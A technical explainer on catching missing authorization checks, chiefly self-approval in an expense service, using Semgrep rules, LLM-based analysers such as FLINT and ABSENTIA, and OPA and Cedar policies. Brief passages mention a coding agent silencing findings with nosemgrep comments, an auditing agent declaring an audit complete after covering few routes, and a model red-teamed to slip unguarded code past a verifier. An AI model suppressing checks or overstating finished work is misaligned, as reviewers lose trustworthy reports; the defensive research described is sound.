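Injection flaws follow a recognisable pattern. In SQL injection, text from a user's request becomes part of a database command, which lets an attacker change the command. To find such flaws, an analyser needs a list of places where user input enters a program (sources) and a list of operations where that input is dangerous (sinks). It traces data from sources to sinks, a method called taint analysis, and reports any flow in which nothing makes the input safe. The same lists work for every application that uses the same language and libraries.

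*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts injection with missing access control, using two handlers from an invoicing application. Both require a login. One inserts a search term into a SQL query, which a taint rule can detect. The other returns any invoice the caller requests by number, without checking that it belongs to the caller's account. The number has to come from the request, so there is no suspicious flow to report. The same handler would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices.

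They describe authorization as a relation, permitted(u, r), between a user u and a resource r. Each application defines this relation for itself. For the expense service, the basic version is

permitted(u, r) ⇔ u is an approver and u.id ≠ r.submitter_id

The broken handler implements only the first half of the rule. Its code contains nothing about the second half, so an analyser that has only the code has no rule to compare it with. A handler without the check is not necessarily faulty either. The application might run the check elsewhere before it calls the handler, so the analyser has to establish that the check does not exist anywhere.

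### What stock rules look for

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful illustration, although they were studying a different question. They wanted to know whether an attacker could predict an application's hidden flaws from its visible features and the model that wrote it. They had six language models generate 1,050 programs and scanned them with two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they then listed the findings that recurred with each feature. These are the CodeQL findings for payment features:

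| Model | Feature | Recurring findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Checkout or payment | SQL injection, no limit on the rate of requests |
| GPT-5.2 | Submit payment | Redirect to an address supplied by the user |
| Composer | Submit payment | No limit on the rate of requests |
| Grok | Submit payment | No limit on the rate of requests |
| Grok | Proceed to checkout | Debug mode left on |

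None of these findings concerns who may make or approve a payment. Even for the feature that manages user permissions, the recurring findings are about request rates, redirects and debug mode. The lists leave out rare findings, so they could be missing an occasional authorization warning. The researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine. Those percentages measure how often a warning is right, so a program with no warnings could still let Alice approve her own report.

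The stock rules that address authorization mostly look for a framework's standard guard, such as a login requirement on a route. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL and Semgrep on known access-control flaws and on the corrected versions of the same code. CodeQL's access-control queries for Python, Java and JavaScript found none of the flaws, and none of those queries checks access to a particular object. Semgrep's rules flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the corrected ones, so its warnings barely distinguished flawed code from corrected code.

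### A rule for the missing guard

A team that knows its own rule can do better with a few lines. Semgrep matches patterns that look like the code they describe. Three dots stand for any code, and a name that starts with `$`, called a metavariable, stands for any name. This rule flags code that approves a report without first comparing the submitter with the current user:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: approval-without-submitter-check
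    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Report approved without comparing submitter and current user
    patterns:
      - pattern: $REPORT.status = "approved"
      - pattern-not-inside: |
          if $REPORT.submitter_id == current_user.$ID:
              raise Forbidden()
          ...
```

The first pattern finds every assignment that approves a report. The second uses `pattern-not-inside` to remove those that come after a guard in the same block of code. Semgrep's documentation recommends this operator for code that is unacceptable unless something else accompanies it. `pattern-not` would fail here because it requires both matches to be the same size, and a guard with all the code after it is larger than a single assignment. The metavariable `$ID` matches both `current_user.id` and `current_user.pk`, since some frameworks allow either.

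The rule flags the broken handler and accepts the version with the two-line guard. It also flags the late guard from the section on negative tests, because the assignment comes before the comparison. But it produces both false positives and false negatives.

**A false positive.** A developer may put the guard in middleware, which is code that the framework runs before it calls a handler:

```python
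@app.middleware
def block_self_approval(request, call_next):
    if request.route == "approve_report":
        report = Report.get(request.params["report_id"])
        if report.submitter_id == request.user.id:
            raise Forbidden()
    return call_next(request)
```

Alice cannot approve her own report, but the rule still flags the handler because the check is in a separate middleware function. The developer will probably silence the warning. If somebody later renames the route, the middleware will stop matching it, the check will no longer run, and the silenced rule will not flag the handler.

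**A false negative.** The guard may compare the wrong field:

```python
    if report.submitter_id == current_user.employee_number:
        raise Forbidden()
```

Alice's employee number differs from her user ID, so the handler lets her approve her own report. The rule reports nothing because `$ID` matches both `employee_number` and `id`.

The rule needs two separate exclusions, one for `id` and one for `pk`. A single exclusion with a condition restricting `$ID` to those names doesn't work, because such conditions in Semgrep can examine only metavariables from positive patterns, and `$ID` appears only in a negative one. Even with both exclusions, the rule compares names, not values, so it cannot detect the mismatched IDs in the payroll import described earlier.

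A rule can also pass because it never matches the approval code. If the application writes `report.set_status(APPROVED)`, the first pattern misses it, and the clean result looks the same as one from a correct program. To catch this, the team should keep a copy of the broken handler, written in the application's current style, and make the build fail if the rule does not flag it.

### The path condition

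The Semgrep rule judges each function separately. Suppose the single and bulk handlers both call a helper, `mark_approved(report)`, which contains the assignment. The rule would flag the helper once, whether both handlers had the guard or neither did. A stronger condition covers the whole path from a request to the write:

for every route e, every write w that approves a report r, and every path from e to w: before w, the path passes a check that compares the caller with r's submitter and ends the request if they are the same person

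This handler violates it:

```python
def approve_report(current_user, report_id, urgent=False):
    report = Report.get(report_id)
    if not urgent:
        refuse_submitter(report, current_user)
    mark_approved(report)
```

An analyser can find the fault with dataflow analysis, which tracks what the program has established at each point. After `refuse_submitter`, the program has established that the caller is not the submitter. On the urgent path, it has established nothing. Where the two paths rejoin, the analyser keeps only the facts that hold on both, so it has none when it reaches `mark_approved`, and it reports the write. If the urgent path ended in an error instead, that path would never reach the write, and the analyser could ignore it.

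Yang and colleagues built a system called FLINT around a condition of this kind. Their definition covers any stored object that a request selects, and it sets four requirements for a valid check. The check must come before the access on the same path. Each requirement rules out a different fault in the expense service:

| The check must | A fault that violates this |
|---|---|
| Act for the logged-in caller | The handler compares the submitter with a user ID taken from the request, where Alice can enter Bob's |
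| Concern the object in question | The bulk handler checks the first report and approves them all |
| End the request if it fails | The handler logs the self-approval and carries on |
| Be strong enough for the operation | The handler requires permission to read the report, then approves it |

In an experiment on 69 known flaws, FLINT flagged 61 of the vulnerable versions. When the researchers switched off the path analysis, so that a valid check counted wherever it appeared in the code, FLINT flagged only 49. The other 12 contained a check, but it came after the access, on another branch, or behind an option that the client could choose.

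### One approve function

General analysis of every path is difficult, but a team can arrange its code so that it hardly needs any. It puts the guard and the write into one function and has every route call it:

```python
# expenses/approvals.py
def approve(report, current_user):
    if "approver" not in current_user.roles:
        raise Forbidden()
    if (report.submitter_id is None
            or report.submitter_id == current_user.id):
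        raise Forbidden()
    report.status = "approved"
    report.save()
    Approval.create(report_id=report.id,
                    approver_id=current_user.id)
```

The handlers become very short:

```python
def approve_report(current_user, report_id):
    approve(Report.get(report_id), current_user)

def approve_batch(current_user, report_ids):
    for report_id in report_ids:
        approve(Report.get(report_id), current_user)
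```

A second Semgrep rule then bans changes to the status anywhere else. It uses the `paths` field, which, according to Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax*, includes or excludes files:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: status-write-outside-approvals
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Only expenses/approvals.py may change the status of a report
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: $REPORT.status = ...
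      - pattern: setattr($REPORT, ...)
      - pattern: $QUERY.update(..., status=..., ...)
    paths:
      exclude:
        - expenses/approvals.py
```

This rule does not have to recognise the guard, so developers can write it in any form. A person can check the path condition by reading `approve`. The functions that submit and reject reports belong in the same file because they also change the status.

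The design also rules out the bulk-route mutant that survived all three tests in the previous section, because the bulk route has no separate guard to remove. A developer could still bypass the shared guard by writing the status directly, but the rule flags that.

The `setattr` pattern covers general edit routes that copy every submitted field into a record, which is how a claimant could approve their own expenses in Dolibarr. It will also flag harmless uses, and so will the first pattern if other records have a `status` field. A more distinctive field name, such as `approval_status`, reduces the false positives.

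The rule does not detect raw SQL commands inside strings or separate programs that write to the same database. It also does not detect a background job that calls `approve` with its own service account as `current_user`, which makes the guard compare Alice with the wrong identity. A coding agent can suppress a finding with a `nosemgrep` comment unless Semgrep runs with the `--disable-nosem` option. The rule files need the same protection from the agent as the approved tests.

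### Systems that infer the missing check

Handwritten rules work only for requirements the team already knows. Three systems published in 2026 use language models to infer which checks an application needs: FLINT; ABSENTIA, which Duarte and colleagues built for web applications; and *Antaeus*, which Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) built for C and C++ projects. The table gives each system's main results. "Model alone" means the same language model without the system's procedure. The table does not rank the systems because their benchmarks differ.

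| | ABSENTIA | FLINT | Antaeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | The same, plus Go and Java | C and C++ |
| Known flaws found | 19 of 30 | 85% of 69, averaged by project | 20 of 35 |
| Model alone | 3 of 30 | 47% | 5 of 35 |
| Warnings to read | 77 per application | On 49% of request handlers | About 50 false alarms per project |
| Cost | Median of $44 per application | $0.006 per handler | About $15 per project |

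All three find far more than the model does alone. ABSENTIA does so mainly because it controls what the model reads. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark, BAC-Bench, have a median of 220 routes. A plain agent allowed 200 turns used only 59 on average, and it ended most runs by treating the audit as complete. ABSENTIA first maps every route and then gives each one to an agent. The agent lists the properties the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each property, and tries to describe a request that would violate it. Examining routes one at a time raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18, which was most of the improvement. Searching for a violating request added only one more flaw but cut warnings by a third.

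BAC-Bench contains 30 published flaws from 25 open-source applications, each with the change that fixed it. ABSENTIA detected 19 of the flaws, and it stopped reporting 17 of those once the fix was in place. Of the 11 it missed, 3 were on routes it never found and 8 were on routes an agent read without flagging the problem. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. A second model confirmed about half of a sample of ABSENTIA's warnings, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample, so developers would have to read at least two warnings for every real fault.

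FLINT addresses a different weakness, the tendency of models to treat code that looks like a check as a working one. In one business-intelligence platform, a function checks whether the caller may delete an access token. But the program builds the token's description from the caller's own identity, so the check always passes and any user can delete anybody's token. The model that FLINT uses did not detect any flaw in this code.

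FLINT therefore uses the model only to propose which data each handler touches and which statements protect it. A conventional program then checks those proposals by tracing where each compared value came from, and it accepts a statement as protection only if it meets the four requirements. In 57 popular applications, FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws, and the researchers confirmed each one with a working attack. Of these flaws, 40 were missing checks and 41 were checks on the wrong object. The researchers also told a model to try to get unguarded code past the verifier. Earlier attempts exposed holes, which the researchers fixed, and all 34 of the model's attempts against the final version failed.

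FLINT's main drawback is false alarms. It flagged 27% of the corrected versions of the 69 flaws, and on a second run the number flagged rose from 21 to 34. Two general coding agents using the same model, Claude Code and Codex CLI, were better at telling vulnerable code from corrected code. Claude Code flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the corrected one in 80% of cases and Codex CLI did so in 74%, compared with 63% for FLINT, though Claude Code cost four to five times as much per handler. The researchers developed FLINT while running it on these datasets, so its results on new code may be worse.

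Antaeus relies on comparing code within a project. Armillotta and colleagues illustrate this with libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One of its functions changed a timeout without first refusing read-only users. Every line was correct, and the missing check was apparent only because similar functions had it. Antaeus ranks the functions most likely to matter and gives the model their surrounding code and a summary of the project. The model lists each sensitive operation and the conditions that would make it safe.

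Antaeus found 20 flaws with the project summary and 11 without it, counting any flaw it found in at least one of three runs. With the summary, it averaged 1,732 false alarms per run across the 35 projects, or about 87 for each of the 20 flaws. Some of these alarms may be real but unreported flaws, since the researchers counted only the one known flaw in each project.

### Would they find a self-approval?

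None of the three evaluations measures this. The closest case, in BAC-Bench, is a fault in git-proxy, a tool that holds code changes until somebody approves them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54585* (2025) says an attacker could create a new branch in a way that bypassed the approval of earlier changes. The fault skips approval altogether rather than letting people approve their own work. ABSENTIA missed it in all five runs.

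FLINT's rules do not fit the no-self-approval rule well. They treat a check that the caller owns a record as granting full authority over it, whereas the expense service must refuse approval when the caller owns the report. FLINT would probably flag the broken handler, since a role check isn't tied to a particular report. But it would probably flag the correct handler too, because the guard never establishes that the caller owns the report. It might also accept a handler that let people approve only their own reports.

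Antaeus has a different problem, even apart from its restriction to C and C++. To reduce false alarms, it discards a warning if most similar code in the project has the same omission. For a missing condition c at an operation s, it finds the set N(s) of similar operations and calculates

cov(c) = (operations in N(s) that also lack c) / |N(s)|

It drops the warning if N(s) is large enough and cov(c) is above a threshold. In the evaluation, this removed a quarter of the false alarms and no real flaws. But if an AI agent wrote single, bulk and delegated approval for the expense service and omitted the guard from all three, each omission would make the others look normal. If only the bulk handler lacked the guard, the comparison would help the team find the omission. FLINT also compares similar handlers, so it too needs some of them to have the check.

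ABSENTIA seems the easiest to adapt. Its agents normally infer each route's properties from the code, so on the broken handler they would have to supply the rule from general knowledge. A team could instead add its written rule to the properties that the agent must try to break on every route. Nobody has measured how well this works, but ABSENTIA costs about $0.20 per route, so it would be cheap to try.

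## Writing and testing the rule in Open Policy Agent

The previous section put the guard and the write in one `approve` function. A policy engine moves the guard out of the application by answering authorization questions from rules kept elsewhere. The application must still query the engine and enforce its answer, and the place where it does so is called the enforcement point.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine that can run as a library inside the application or as a separate program beside it. According to OPA's *Philosophy*, separating policy from the service lets the people responsible for a policy read, change and distribute it independently. In an expenses system, somebody in finance could review one short file, and the single, bulk and delegated approval routes could all use the same rule.

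### One approval request, from the application to the engine and back

Suppose Alice, whose user ID is 1, asks to approve report 17, her own hotel bill. The approval handler is the enforcement point:

```python
def approve_report(current_user, report_id):
    report = Report.get(report_id)
    question = {"input": {
        "action": "approve",
        "user": {"id": current_user.id, "roles": current_user.roles},
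        "report": {"submitter_id": report.submitter_id,
                   "status": report.status},
    }}
    reply = requests.post(OPA_URL + "/v1/data/expenses/allow",
                          json=question, timeout=2)
    reply.raise_for_status()
    if reply.json().get("result") is not True:
        raise Forbidden()

    report.status = "approved"
    report.save()
    Approval.create(report_id=report.id, approver_id=current_user.id)
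```

The handler loads the report and sends OPA the facts the rule needs, including both IDs. OPA passes them to the policy as `input`, evaluates the rule `allow` in the package `expenses`, and replies with `{"result": false}`. The handler then raises `Forbidden` and changes nothing.

The handler tests for "not true" because OPA has a third possible answer. As Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* explains, when a rule has no value, OPA still returns the status code for success but leaves `result` out of the reply. A misspelled address, such as `/v1/data/expense/allow`, has the same effect. A handler that refused only on an explicit "false" would then approve the report:

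| OPA's reply | Handler refuses unless `result` is true | Handler refuses only if `result` is false |
|---|---|---|
| `{"result": true}` | approves | approves |
| `{"result": false}` | refuses | refuses |
| `{}` | refuses | **approves** |

*Exploring Rego* (Bristowe, Fenton and Allford, 2026) compares this to a secure door. A door that opens only on "allow" stays shut when there is no answer, but one that opens unless the answer is "do not allow" lets strangers in.

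If OPA is down, `requests.post` raises an exception before the handler writes anything, so the handler fails closed. Catching that exception to keep approvals working during an outage would make the handler fail open.

New users sometimes leave out the word `input` at the start of the question, as anderseknert reported in *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body* (2022), a request on OPA's issue tracker. OPA treats any other top-level field as metadata, so the policy receives no facts. If the policy refuses by default, it blocks every approval and the team notices immediately. If the application instead queries a `deny` rule and refuses only when that rule is true, anyone can approve anything.

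### Rego and the static form of the rule

OPA policies are written in Rego. A Rego rule has a name and a set of conditions in braces, and it takes effect only if all the conditions hold. When several rules share a name, only one of them needs to take effect. If none does, the name is undefined rather than false. A line such as `default allow := false` supplies a value for that case.

Open Policy Agent's *Access Control Systems* includes an example of separation of duty. It lists pairs of roles that nobody should hold together, such as creating and approving payments, and finds every user who holds both. A version for the expense service could be:

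```rego
package roles

user_roles := {
    "alice": ["employee", "approver"],
    "bob": ["approver"],
    "carol": ["employee"],
}

conflicting_roles := [{"employee", "approver"}]

violation contains user if {
    some user, roles in user_roles
    some pair in conflicting_roles
    every role in pair { role in roles }
}
```

The result is a set containing only Alice. This is the static form, which is too strict here because the company wants Alice to hold both roles. It also only reports violations. According to the documentation, OPA's interface cannot yet reject an improper role assignment, so somebody has to read the list and act on it. The same page describes the dynamic form in one sentence and leaves it out of scope.

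### Two policies that treat a missing submitter differently

There are two natural ways to write the dynamic form. The first uses a separate `deny` rule:

```rego
package expenses

default allow := false

allow if {
    not deny
    input.action == "approve"
    input.report.status == "submitted"
    "approver" in input.user.roles
}

deny if {
    input.report.submitter_id == input.user.id
}
```

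The second puts an inequality inside the `allow` rule:

```rego
package expenses

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "approve"
    input.report.status == "submitted"
    "approver" in input.user.roles
    input.report.submitter_id != input.user.id
}
```

Both deny Alice approval of a report she submitted and allow her to approve Carol's. They differ when the input has no `submitter_id`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, any expression that refers to an undefined value, including a comparison with `!=`, is itself undefined.

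In the first policy, the comparison is undefined, so `deny` is undefined too. Rego's `not` treats undefined like false, which makes `not deny` true, and OPA allows the request. In the second policy, the undefined inequality prevents the `allow` rule from taking effect, so the default applies and OPA refuses the request. The policies look equivalent, but only the second fails closed. Cedar, covered in the next section, has a related risk because it skips any policy that causes an error.

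The second policy is still not safe. The handler above always sends a `submitter_id` field. If an imported report has no submitter, Python's `None` becomes `null` in the JSON, and in Rego `null` is an ordinary value. It differs from 1, so the inequality holds and Alice can approve the report. The text `"1"` also differs from the number 1. This table shows what happens when Alice tries to approve a report with each kind of submitter ID:

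| `submitter_id` in the input | Separate `deny` rule | Inequality in `allow` | Inequality with type checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3` (Carol) | allows | allows | allows |
| `1` (Alice) | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| missing | **allows** | refuses | refuses |
| `null` | **allows** | **allows** | refuses |
| `"1"` (text) | **allows** | **allows** | refuses |

The last column requires both IDs to be numbers before it compares them. This check does not help with the payroll import described earlier, because employee number 4071 is also a number.

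The inequality has another weakness. Because rules with the same name are alternatives, it restricts only the `allow` rule that contains it. Suppose somebody later adds a rule for urgent claims:

```rego
allow if {
    input.action == "approve"
    input.report.urgent
    "approver" in input.user.roles
}
```

Alice can now approve her own report by marking it urgent. A safer layout gives the separation-of-duty condition its own name and requires it in a single `allow` rule:

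```rego
package expenses

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    different_person
}

permitted if {
    input.action == "approve"
    input.report.status == "submitted"
    "approver" in input.user.roles
}

different_person if {
    is_number(input.report.submitter_id)
    is_number(input.user.id)
    input.report.submitter_id != input.user.id
}
```

The rule for urgent claims would then be another `permitted` rule, and `different_person` would still apply to it. A reviewer has to check that nobody adds a second `allow`. Naming the check positively also helps, because OPA refuses the request if `different_person` is undefined for any reason.

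### Testing the policy with `opa test`

OPA has its own test runner, which Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes. A test is a Rego rule whose name starts with `test_`, and the keyword `with` replaces the real input with test data. One test can hold a table of named cases, so the six pairs from the first section fit into a single rule:

```rego
package expenses_test

import data.expenses

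users := {
    "alice": {"id": 1, "roles": ["employee", "approver"]},
    "bob": {"id": 2, "roles": ["approver"]},
    "carol": {"id": 3, "roles": ["employee"]},
}

test_pairs[note] if {
    some note, tc in {
        "Bob, Carol's report": {"by": "carol", "caller": "bob", "ok": true},
        "Alice, Carol's report": {"by": "carol", "caller": "alice", "ok": true},
        "Carol, her own": {"by": "carol", "caller": "carol", "ok": false},
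        "Bob, Alice's report": {"by": "alice", "caller": "bob", "ok": true},
        "Carol, Alice's report": {"by": "alice", "caller": "carol", "ok": false},
        "Alice, her own": {"by": "alice", "caller": "alice", "ok": false},
    }
    request := {
        "action": "approve",
        "user": users[tc.caller],
        "report": {"status": "submitted",
                   "submitter_id": users[tc.by].id},
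    }
    result := expenses.allow with input as request
    result == tc.ok
}
```

The three cases that expect `true` are positive controls. If someone removes `different_person` from the `allow` rule, only the last of the six cases fails. The table should also include cases where the submitter ID is missing, null or text, because the three policies compared above give the same results for the ordinary pairs.

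A more common style is a single negated test:

```rego
test_alice_cannot_approve_her_own_report if {
    not expenses.allow with input as {
        "action": "approve",
        "user": {"id": 1, "role": ["employee", "approver"]},
        "report": {"status": "submitted", "submitter_id": 1},
    }
}
```

This test passes, but it would still pass if somebody deleted `different_person` from the policy, because the test misspells the field `roles` as `role`. The policy finds no roles for Alice, `permitted` is undefined, and OPA refuses her for the same reason it refuses Carol. Rego gives no warning, because a missing field is not an error. If a test where Bob approves Alice's report had the same misspelling, OPA would refuse Bob and the test would fail. A positive control that shares its input with the negative test therefore exposes the mistake.

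A misspelling in the policy itself can be worse. If the separate `deny` rule refers to `submiter_id`, it never takes effect, and everyone with the approver role can approve their own reports. Open Policy Agent's *Using schemas to enhance the Rego type checker* gives a similar example, in which one extra letter stops a policy from catching software images from an untrusted source. OPA can catch these errors if it is given a schema, which describes the fields the input may contain. It checks the policy's references against the schema and reports any undefined one, along with the names it expected.

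The schema helps only if it is detailed enough. Open Policy Agent's *Enhanced Type Checking for OPA with JSON Schema Annotations* gives an example in which a similar misspelling goes undetected because the schema leaves that part of the input generic. An expense schema that defined `report` only as an object would likewise miss `submiter_id`. A schema also doesn't replace the positive controls, because it checks the policy's references and not the data in a test.

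#### Tests that do not run

By default, `opa test` succeeds even when it runs no tests. A build that selects tests with a misspelled name pattern, such as `-r self_aproval`, would therefore pass every time. The `--fail-on-empty` option makes such a build fail.

That option helps only if no tests run. If somebody deletes the self-approval test and leaves one other test in the folder, the build still passes. OPA also skips any test whose name starts with `todo_`. The script from the section on measuring tests, which requires particular test names, can be adapted to read OPA's JSON results. It would not detect the removal of a single row from the table, so Alice's attempt should also have its own test.

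#### What the coverage report shows

With the `--coverage` option, OPA lists which lines of the policy it evaluated. If the line at the head of a rule is uncovered, the rule's conditions were never all true together. An uncovered condition was never evaluated. OPA's optimisations can skip lines that could not affect the result, so an uncovered line does not always indicate a missing test.

For the no-self-approval rule, the coverage report is even less informative in OPA than in Python. A single test in which Bob approves Carol's report covers every line of `allow`, `permitted` and `different_person`, because OPA evaluates all their conditions and all three rules take effect. The lines are covered even though no test has attempted a self-approval. In the Python handler, the same test would leave the guard's `raise Forbidden()` uncovered.

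The separate `deny` rule does a little better here, because its first line stays uncovered until a test has somebody approve their own report. But Carol's attempt to approve her own report covers that line, since OPA evaluates `deny` before it checks her roles. The coverage report can therefore reach 100% without a test in which Alice approves her own report.

### Where the history comes from

The policy so far compares the caller with one submitter. The stricter rule from earlier sections bars anyone who has ever been the report's submitter, so it requires a history of submitters. OPA does not record this history itself. It decides from facts in the request, data loaded beforehand, or data that the policy fetches from another service during the decision.

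Data loaded into OPA beforehand can be out of date. If OPA received the list of submitters an hour ago, the list won't show that Alice submitted a report five minutes ago. Sending the history with each request avoids this, because the handler has just read the report from the database.

The obvious way to check a list is also wrong:

```rego
different_person if {
    some id in input.report.all_submitter_ids
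    id != input.user.id
}
```

Suppose Alice submits her hotel bill, Bob rejects it and Carol resubmits it, so the list is `[1, 3]`. When Alice asks to approve it, OPA looks for any ID in the list that differs from hers, finds Carol's, and allows the request. Bristowe and colleagues describe `!=` inside a loop as a mistake that catches almost every newcomer to Rego. The rule has to use `every`:

```rego
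different_person if {
    is_number(input.user.id)
    count(input.report.all_submitter_ids) > 0
    every id in input.report.all_submitter_ids {
        is_number(id)
        id != input.user.id
    }
}
```

The `count` line is necessary because a statement about every member of an empty list is automatically true. Without it, any approver could approve a report with no recorded submitters.

#### A standard format for the history

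*XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024), from the standards organisation OASIS, describes a general way to supply such a history. XACML is the policy language that Martin and Xie used for their mutants. Like OPA, an XACML engine keeps almost no information between requests.

The specification begins with an argument against enforcing separation of duty through roles. A static ban applies only to the roles someone holds now, so a person could submit a request, change jobs and then approve it. A ban on activating both roles in one session has the weakness described in the first section. OASIS concludes that conflicting roles are only a proxy for conflicting actions. Its method therefore checks what people have done to an item, regardless of how they got permission.

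When the engine permits an action, its reply can include an obligation, an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out. Here the instruction is to store an action history record and attach it to every later request about the same item. The record identifies the item, the separation-of-duty constraint and the transaction. The format recommends but does not require that the record also name the action and the person, so a conforming record can omit the person, which makes it useless for this rule.

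The rule needs a separate transaction identifier when one item has several requests in progress. For example, two people might each ask to withdraw money from the same account, and either could still be eligible to approve the other's request. An expense report is a single transaction, so its own ID is enough.

OASIS demonstrates the method with a purchase order. In this example, Bob is an accountant and Alice heads his department. Any employee may raise an order, and the head of that employee's department may approve it. A separate rule bars the person who raised an order from approving it, and a refusal overrides any permission.

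| Request | History attached | Result | What the enforcement point stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob raises order 32154 | none | permit | Bob raised it |
| Bob asks to approve it | Bob raised it | deny | nothing new |
| Alice asks to approve it | Bob raised it | permit | Alice approved it |

The second row has the same flaw as the test in which Carol tries to approve her own expenses. Bob is not a department head, so the engine would refuse him even without the separation-of-duty rule, as OASIS acknowledges. A better test would have Alice, who heads her department, raise an order and try to approve it. This would also show that nobody can approve Alice's orders, because the policy lets only her department head approve them and the separation-of-duty rule stops her from approving her own.

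The second problem in Bob's approval request, as printed, is a type mismatch. The policy looks for a transaction identifier of type "URI", but the history in Bob's request labels it as a string. XACML treats these as different types, so the policy would ignore the record and refuse Bob for lack of evidence that anyone had raised the order. A test that checked only for a refusal would still pass. The policy fails closed because it requires a record of the order being raised, much as the `count` line in the Rego policy requires a submitter.

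OASIS advises policy authors to refuse access if a request lacks the identifier they use for people, but the example purchase-order policy treats that identifier as optional. If a department head's request arrived without one, the engine would find no match in the history and would permit the approval.

OASIS makes the enforcement point responsible for the history because that point is usually closest to the stored item. The expense service already keeps a list of submitters with each report, so it needs no separate records. The specification is more useful when several applications act on the same item. If submissions and approvals are handled by different applications that cannot share records, the approval application has no history to send. OASIS suggests placing an intermediary between the applications and the engine to store the records for all of them.

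### Checking settings instead of requests

A team cannot add an enforcement point to software it doesn't control, but it can write a policy that checks that software's settings. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes such a policy for code repositories. It reports a medium-severity violation if a repository lets people approve their own changes, and cites separation of duties as the reason.

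A check like this can run over hundreds of repositories without anyone having to attempt a self-approval. It covers only the setting at the time of the check, so it does not show whether somebody approved their own change earlier, while the setting was off, or whether an exception elsewhere weakens the setting, as GitLab's editable approval rules can.

### What a policy engine cannot see

OPA evaluates only the requests sent to it. If the general edit route lets Alice set `report.status` to "approved" without querying OPA, the policy has no effect, however well the team has tested it. Adding a policy engine to Dolibarr would not have fixed its fault if the developers had connected only the dedicated approval route. The static rule from the previous section still helps because it restricts status changes to one file, and the `approve` function in that file can be the enforcement point.

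OPA can also help find routes that bypass it. When a team turns on decision logging, each OPA reply includes a unique decision ID. If the service stores that ID with the approval, any approval without an ID probably came through a route that didn't query OPA.

False input is harder to detect. Several faults from earlier sections would produce it, such as a handler that takes the caller's ID from the request, a background job that sends its service account's ID, or code that fills `submitter_id` from `report.last_editor_id`. In each case, OPA compares two different IDs and correctly allows the request it received.

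Policy tests cannot catch this, because they supply their own input and never run the code that looks up the two IDs. The negative tests described earlier do run that code if they go through the real application and a real copy of OPA. Some teams replace OPA with a stand-in during tests to save time. If the stand-in refuses everything, Alice's test passes whatever IDs the handler sends. If it refuses Alice by name and allows Bob, the positive control passes too, but this still doesn't show that the handler sends the right IDs.

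## Forbidding self-approval in Cedar and proving it

Tests of a Rego policy cover only the requests that somebody lists or generates. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also lets a team prove statements about every possible request. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the language's designers restricted what policies can express, for example by leaving out general loops, to make such proofs possible. The application queries Cedar from an enforcement point, as it would query OPA.

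### Requests, entities and the schema

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever wants to act, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is the item they want to do it to. The context holds other facts about the request, such as the time or, for a delegated approval, the person whose authority the caller is using. When Alice asks to approve her hotel bill, the request is:

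| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | `User::"1"` |
| Action | `Action::"approve"` |
| Resource | `Report::"17"` |
| Context | empty |

The first three values refer to entities, each with a type and an ID. The application supplies data about these entities along with the request. In this data, user 1 belongs to the employee and approver roles, and the submitter of report 17 is `User::"1"`.

A schema declares which entities and actions exist:

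```cedar
entity Role;
entity User in [Role];
entity Report { submitter?: User };
action approve appliesTo { principal: [User], resource: [Report] };
```

The question mark makes `submitter` optional, because imported reports may not have one.

### The forbid rule

Two policies are enough for the expense service. To keep the example short, they do not check the report's status.

```cedar
@id("approvers-approve")
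permit (
    principal in Role::"approver",
    action == Action::"approve",
    resource
);

@id("no-self-approval")
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"approve",
    resource
)
when { resource.submitter == principal };
```

Cedar's documentation sets out how the engine combines them:

1. If any `forbid` policy matches, Cedar denies the request.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` policy matches, Cedar allows it.
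3. Otherwise, Cedar denies it.

Alice's request to approve her own report matches both policies, so Cedar denies it. Bob's request to approve the same report matches only the `permit`, so Cedar allows it.

The order of the policies makes no difference. A `permit` added later for urgent claims cannot override the `forbid`, whereas a second `allow` rule in Rego can override a ban. A reviewer can therefore understand the `forbid` without reading any other policy.

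Common Fate, which sells software for granting temporary access to cloud accounts, uses almost the same rule. In its *Simplifying Just-in-Time Access Governance using Cedar* (2024), the resource is a grant of access, and a `forbid` blocks approval when the caller created the request (`principal == resource.principal`). Another policy lets the security team approve any request. Without the `forbid`, members of that team could approve their own access, as Alice could. The `forbid` covers only approval, so people can still close requests they no longer need.

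The timesheet example in Cedar's guide doesn't forbid self-approval. In the *Best practice* page on roles, workers submit timesheets, approvers approve them, and one person may hold both roles. The policy lets approvers approve any timesheet, including their own. In later versions of the example, *RBAC with groups and resource-specific roles* limits approvers by country, *Adding attribute-based conditions* limits them by project, and *Role management using policy templates* assigns the role to individuals through templates. None of these versions checks whether the approver is also the worker who submitted the timesheet. The omission is understandable because the pages are about managing roles, but a developer or AI agent who copied the policies would reproduce the broken handler's fault.

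### How the rule can fail open

Suppose a payroll import creates report 18 without a submitter, and Alice asks to approve it. Cedar cannot read `resource.submitter`, so the `forbid` raises an error and Cedar skips it. The `permit` still matches, so Alice can approve the report.

Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever a policy causes an error, but then one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could make an application refuse everything. Cedar skips the faulty policy instead. This can only remove access if the policy is a `permit`, but it can grant access if the policy is a `forbid`, as Cedar's guide to data types warns.

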